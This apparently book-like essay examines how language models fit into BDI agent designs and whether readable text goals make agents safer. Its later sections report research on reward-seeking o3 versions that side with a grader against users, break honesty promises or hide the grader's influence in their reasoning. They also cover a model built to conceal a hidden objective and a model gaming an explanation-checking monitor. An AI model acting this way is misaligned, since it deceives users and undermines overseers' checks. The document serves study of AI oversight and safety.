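A large language model is a neural network trained on a huge amount of text to continue a given text. Developers now use such models for work that BDI programmers did by hand, such as interpreting observations, writing plans and choosing the next action. A language model could supply the knowledge that the household agent dangerously lacked. Almost any current model will mention carbon monoxide if someone asks about lighting a gas heater in a sealed bedroom. But that knowledge is in the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. An engineer can't read the weights as clauses, or be sure that the knowledge will affect the model's output when it matters.

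How much a language model weakens the earlier checks depends on how much of the reasoning cycle it takes over. Some agents keep an ordinary interpreter and use a model only to match plans to situations or to talk to people. Others follow plans that a model has written. A third group stores goals, memories and plans as plain text, and the model determines how the agent uses them.

### Matching plans to situations

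Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso (2024), in *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments*, describe NatBDI, an agent of the first kind. It plays ScienceWorld, a text game with elementary-school science tasks such as boiling water. Programmers write its plans in a restricted form of English. A plan for the household agent would look like this:

```
IF your task is to warm the bedroom
CONSIDERING the heater is in the bedroom
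   AND the window is open
THEN:
light the heater
```

On each turn, the agent does the following:

1. It reads a description of its current location and splits it into sentences. These become its beliefs and replace all the old ones.
2. It looks for plans whose "IF" line matches its task.
3. A language model judges whether the beliefs support each plan's "CONSIDERING" lines, contradict them or do neither.
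4. If the beliefs support all of a plan's conditions, the agent follows its steps. A step that begins "PLAN TO" sets a subgoal.
5. If no plan is usable, or the plan fails, the agent falls back on a policy that it has learned by trial and error from rewards.

Ichida and colleagues report that even a few written plans greatly improved performance over agents that relied on learning alone.

NatBDI's plans have the same parts as AgentSpeak's and leave out the same information. In one of the paper's examples, the agent gets a metal pot by opening a cupboard. The plan works because its writer knew the pot was in the cupboard, but the plan doesn't include that fact.

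The test of a plan's conditions is looser than in AgentSpeak. Ichida and colleagues give the example of a report that several airlines in a poll saw their costs rise. Most readers would accept that some companies in the poll reported higher costs, although this doesn't strictly follow. This looseness helps an agent cope with ordinary language, but it might also let "the window is open a crack" satisfy the condition "the window is open", even though a crack may not let in enough air for a gas heater.

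An engineer can still model-check the plan library by treating the language model as an unreliable sensor. The checker would explore both yes and no as answers to every question about whether a condition holds, much as the Liverpool team explored every combination of percepts. The proof would not cover the fallback policy, which can choose actions that appear in no plan. Properties about beliefs also need care, because an agent that lights a stove and walks into the hallway replaces its beliefs with a description of the hallway and no longer has any belief about the stove.

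The model has an even smaller role in ChatBDI, which lets people talk to existing Jason agents by translating each sentence into the closest term in the agent's program that might trigger a plan. Gatti uses ChatBDI in VEsNA, a framework for Jason agents with bodies in three-dimensional virtual worlds. Earlier proofs about an agent's plans still hold, but they cover only what happens after the translation. If someone says "don't warm the bedroom" and the closest term is `warm_bedroom`, the agent will try to warm the bedroom, even if its plans have been proved correct.

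### Plans that a model writes

In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues add a plan-writing procedure to AgentSpeak. When the agent needs a plan, the procedure sends a language model the agent's goals, beliefs, existing plans and available actions. It then extracts new plans from the answer and adds them to the agent's plan library. The new plans may introduce new goals and beliefs, but they may use only the agent's existing actions.

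In their example, an agent on a grid has the goal of reaching home, but it has no plan for this and can't see home from where it is. A good answer from the model would be three plans, which look roughly like this in Jason's notation:

```
+!reach(X) : there_is(X, here).
+!reach(X) : there_is(X, D) <- move(D).
+!reach(X) : not there_is(X, _)
   <- ?random_free_dir(D); move(D); !reach(X).
```

The first plan applies when the agent has already arrived, and does nothing. The second applies when the target is in a neighbouring square, and moves the agent there. The third applies when the target is out of sight, and has the agent pick a random free direction, move that way and try again. The agent has no plan yet for picking the direction, so it queries the model for one. The model returns a plan that accepts any direction the agent believes is free, except staying where it is.

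Despite its name, that last plan contains nothing random. If the interpreter always takes the first free direction in its list of beliefs, and the list always puts west before east and east before south, the agent will move east from the top left corner of the grid. From the next square it will move west, back into the corner, and it can repeat these two moves forever. A model checker would find the loop, but someone skimming the plan might trust the word "random" and miss it.

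Names matter more here than in ordinary AgentSpeak, where a programmer can rename `eat` as `polish_shoes` without changing what the agent does. Ciatto and colleagues deliberately have the model rely on the everyday meanings of names instead of stated preconditions and effects. The connection between an action and its result therefore depends on how the model interprets the action's name. The model might well add a condition about the window if the household agent's action were called `light_gas_heater`, but with the name `heat_on` it would have no information that gas was involved.

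A plan written by the model is ordinary agent code, so engineers can test it, model-check it or put a safety shield around it. A program can also easily enforce the rule against unknown actions, which limits the agent whatever the model writes. The rule would not stop the model from combining two permitted actions, such as closing the window and lighting the heater.

Timing is the harder problem, because each new plan changes the program that the engineer checked. The agent can call the plan-writing procedure during a task, and the plans it receives can contain further calls. Some of the satellite checks took over an hour. An agent that needed a new plan quickly couldn't wait that long, so its designers would have to approve plans in advance or rely on checks made while it runs.

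### Goals and memories as plain text

The best-known agents of the third kind live in Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe how they work in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. Each agent starts with a written backstory that gives its job, relationships and goals. As it moves around, a program adds descriptions of what it observes to a file called the memory stream. A language model scores the memories for importance and picks out those relevant to the present situation. From time to time the model writes more general conclusions, such as what the agent values, and the program adds these to the file. Each day the model writes a plan based on the selected memories, and it can revise the plan as things happen. One agent, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the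 day asking people to vote for him.

*Large Language Models as Theory of Mind Aware Generative Agents* (2025) reduces a conversational agent of this kind to one line. In slightly simplified notation:

next utterance = LLM(*P*, *T*, *H*)

Here *P* is the instructions, *T* is a text listing the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, and *H* is the conversation so far. The model receives the beliefs and intentions only as text, so nothing guarantees that its output will reflect them, whereas an AgentSpeak interpreter cannot adopt a plan whose context condition fails.

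Agiollo and Omicini note that a text memory like this maps easily onto a BDI agent's beliefs. The mapping works as a way of labelling the parts, but the agent also has whatever the model absorbed in training. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, compare a language model with a traditional knowledge base, which keeps a new fact until someone removes it. If a user tells a model that Google has a new chief executive, the model can use the statement for the rest of the conversation, but its weights don't change and the next user gets the old answer. The text memory can therefore conflict with what the model absorbed in training, and only the memory is a list that people can read.

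Even the readable part may not reach the model when it is needed. If someone wrote "never light the heater with the window shut" in an agent's memory, the rule would have no effect whenever the model didn't select it as relevant.

Few of the earlier checks work on this design. It has no consequence clause to correct and no plan library to search. A model checker could confirm that the file contains a certain sentence, but it could not work out what the agent would do as a result, because there are far too many possible texts and network states to explore. Developers can still run the agent many times and count its failures, though the count is reliable only for situations like those they tried. They can also simulate or block the agent's actions, since neither method depends on how the agent chose the actions.

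### The argument that readable agents are safer

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think these agents, which they call language agents, make AI considerably safer. Their argument requires only that the agents behave as though they have beliefs and desires. They compare language agents with systems that learn their goals from rewards, which have three problems.

Designers often reward the wrong thing. One team wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The robot learned to flip the block over instead. The designers of a language agent can write "put the red block on the blue block", and the model interprets that as stacking the blocks, not flipping one.

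The second is that a system can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward. One agent learned to open chests with keys in a place where keys were scarce, and it kept collecting keys even when it had more than it needed. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect a language agent to understand that keys are only useful for opening chests, and to stop collecting them when it has enough.

The third problem is that people can't read a neural network's reasons. A language agent's goals and plans are sentences, so people, or a simpler AI, could read them and shut the agent down if it planned something dangerous.

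To illustrate how much this might matter, they start from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimates, which imply about a 10% chance that people catastrophically lose control of artificial general intelligence if anyone builds it. They divide two of his four probabilities by ten and halve a third, which lowers the chance to about 0.05%. With milder reductions, it is 1.9%. The arithmetic is right, but the reductions are their judgement, so the result can't be more reliable than the argument for them. It also covers only loss of control, as Kirk-Giannini makes clear in a reply to Yum, who worries that malicious people could use well-aligned AI to cause harm.

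The whole argument depends on the written goals determining the agent's behaviour. If something else determines it, people can't predict what the agent will do by reading the file or change what it does by editing the file. The file would then resemble the small agent in Jilk's example, which always reported good choices while the rest of the machine acted regardless of them.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give several reasons not to worry much about the underlying model having goals of its own. Nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, so it has no reason to give misleading ones. Its weights don't change while the agent runs, so to follow a secret long-term plan it would have to leave notes in the memory file, where people could find them. An older, trusted model could also grade each plan for danger before the agent acts.

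The first reason is weaker now, because developers train models with rewards specifically to act as agents, and a model that receives a list of tools can easily infer that its answers have effects. The second overlooks that a model with the same tendency every time the program calls it can pursue the same aim without notes. Grading plans is more promising, but it catches only what appears in the plan. A commenter on the forum version of the paper also asked why it contains so little about attacks on the underlying model. Such attacks had led an earlier researcher, Paul Christiano, to propose demanding defences.

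### Reasons given and reasons hidden

Models often write out their reasoning before they act, and engineers can read that too, but it may leave out something that influenced the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues put hints about the answer into prompts and found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini tried similar prompts on GPT-4 and did not find this problem.

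More recent evidence concerns a different influence, the "grader" that scores a model's answers during training. In one example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a random odd number, but the prompt also contains stray data suggesting that a grader will reward even numbers. The model, a version of OpenAI's o3 from partway through training, reasons that it should please the grader and answers "4", even though the user's request was clear.

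The written reasoning showed what had happened here, but it doesn't always. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested two such versions of o3 on tasks designed to bring out this behaviour. The models mentioned graders in 30–32% of runs but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of runs, a model acted to please the grader without mentioning it.

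The paper also reviews evidence from the internal activity of other models. While Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads this activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled runs, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its scores fell, which suggests that the representation was affecting what it did.

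A model can also hide an objective throughout a conversation. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits flaws in the systems that score AI answers and conceals this. They built it deliberately as practice for model auditors, so it is not evidence of how common hidden objectives are.

### An agent that picks up useless keys

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, compared a model's actions with its internal picture of the world. Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. It received a complete text map of a grid with walls and a goal square, and chose one move at a time.

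Some of the grids come close to testing Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's prediction about keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. With the door removed, the key had no use, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% on the same grid without a key.

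Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games and doesn't always suppress that association in favour of the goal in the prompt. If so, the written goal has most, but not all, of the influence. A larger model might ignore the key, but an engineer couldn't tell from the prompt which other associations remained.

The team trained a second, small network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The reconstruction identified about 70–75% of squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. The team could then check whether a bad move was a sensible response to a mistaken belief about the map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one.

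Evidence of this sort would let an engineer tell a false belief from a bad choice in a language model, as a BDI agent's records do, but it is still weak. In mazes, where usually only one of the four directions is right, the figure was 37.4%, compared with roughly 25% for random moves. Overall, the agent's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one, at about 87% compared with 82.5%, so the reconstruction is at best an imprecise copy of whatever the model uses.

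Arghal and colleagues also altered the network's internal activity to see whether the moves would change. The moves changed only when the team altered all the layers at once, and the team says it has not established a causal link between the activity and the moves. In a BDI agent, the interpreter's code specifies how the agent's internal state leads to its actions.

### Whom the model sides with

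Højmark and colleagues found a way to test how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They changed what the model believed and observed what it did. This dependence is normally hard to see, because a model that tries to please the grader and one that tries to help the user act alike whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour.

They therefore made the two disagree. The team wrote thousands of fake articles, memos and transcripts, and trained two copies of the same model on them. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a feature *f*, such as a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer the alternative. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. The measure is

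gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers it − rate of *f* when users prefer it

If the first copy uses the compact style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative for a model that favoured users and zero for one that ignored both.

The disagreement is necessary because a model can extend a new belief about one party to others. In an early trial with only one party's preference, the team trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. The model then read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

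The main experiment used four versions of o3 from a single training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly. The versions differed little in how they handled conflicts between other parties, such as users and the company's leadership.

The team then replaced coding style with honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, which it needed to finish its task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

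| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Someone who tested the late version only under the second belief would have thought it fairly honest. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

The method passed most of the team's own checks. The team trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short coding tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, however, the model trained to please users appeared to slightly favour the grader. Two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests provided a more independent check. The cheating raised the average gap on one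 coding feature from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

The results come from one training run and mostly short tasks, and these versions of o3 lacked the safety training that a released model gets. Training on fake documents may also have changed the models in other ways. Still, the large difference between 87% and 9% is hard to explain if the grader had no influence on the late version.

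This gives some support to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. The late version behaved much like an agent with beliefs and desires, since changing a belief changed its actions predictably. But neither the belief nor the desire was stored in a file. An engineer who read "finish the task honestly" in the agent's list of goals would also need to know what the model believed its grader wanted.

The experiment also shows that editing a belief stored in a model's weights is hard. Each copy needed about 20 million tokens, or word fragments, of documents. Even then, a model could sometimes state the new belief when asked but fail to use it in a task.

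### Keeping the rules outside the model

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) proposes that a language model suggest beliefs and plans, and that ordinary software decide what to do with them. Explicit rules determine when a suggested goal becomes an intention, whether the situation still supports that intention, and when to reconsider it. This restores much of the BDI reasoning cycle, with the model as one component.

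His example is an agent that looks after electric vehicles. When a battery overheats, the software sets a diagnosis task. The language model suggests a cause and proposes collecting more temperature data, running a simulation and, if the risk is too high, limiting the vehicle's power. Separate programs check that the explanation fits known faults, that the agent has permission for each step, and that each command has the right form. If the simulation predicts too much risk, a supervisor program authorises the power limit, which people can later reverse. If any check fails, the agent does nothing to the vehicle and alerts a person.

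Engineers can verify these outer rules without understanding the model. They can replace it with a stand-in that proposes anything at all, and have a model checker confirm a property such as

□(A*limit_power* → B*risk_high*)

This means the agent limits the power only when its records show a high risk. The Liverpool team did something similar when it gave its consequence engine random predictions. The proof would still hold if the developers switched to a different model, but it would not show that the model ever proposes the right repair or that the simulation is accurate. Somebody also had to write down the known faults and the risk limit, so the household agent would need a rule about heaters and windows. A language model could at least help by suggesting hazards in advance for engineers to check and turn into rules.

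*The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) defines a standard vocabulary for recording which belief led to a desire, which goal a plan serves and when each held. Such records would help people investigate mistakes. They describe what the outer software did if that software fills them in as it adopts goals and plans, but if the language model fills them in, they are only more of the model's stated reasoning.

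The outer checks also have to work when the model has learned to seek approval from whatever evaluates it. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor on a working system as a kind of grader, so Nowaczyk's program for checking explanations would be a grader too. A model that sought its approval could learn which explanations the program accepts, whether or not they are true. A rule that blocks the heater whenever a sensor shows the window shut is harder to get around, because it doesn't use the model's explanation.
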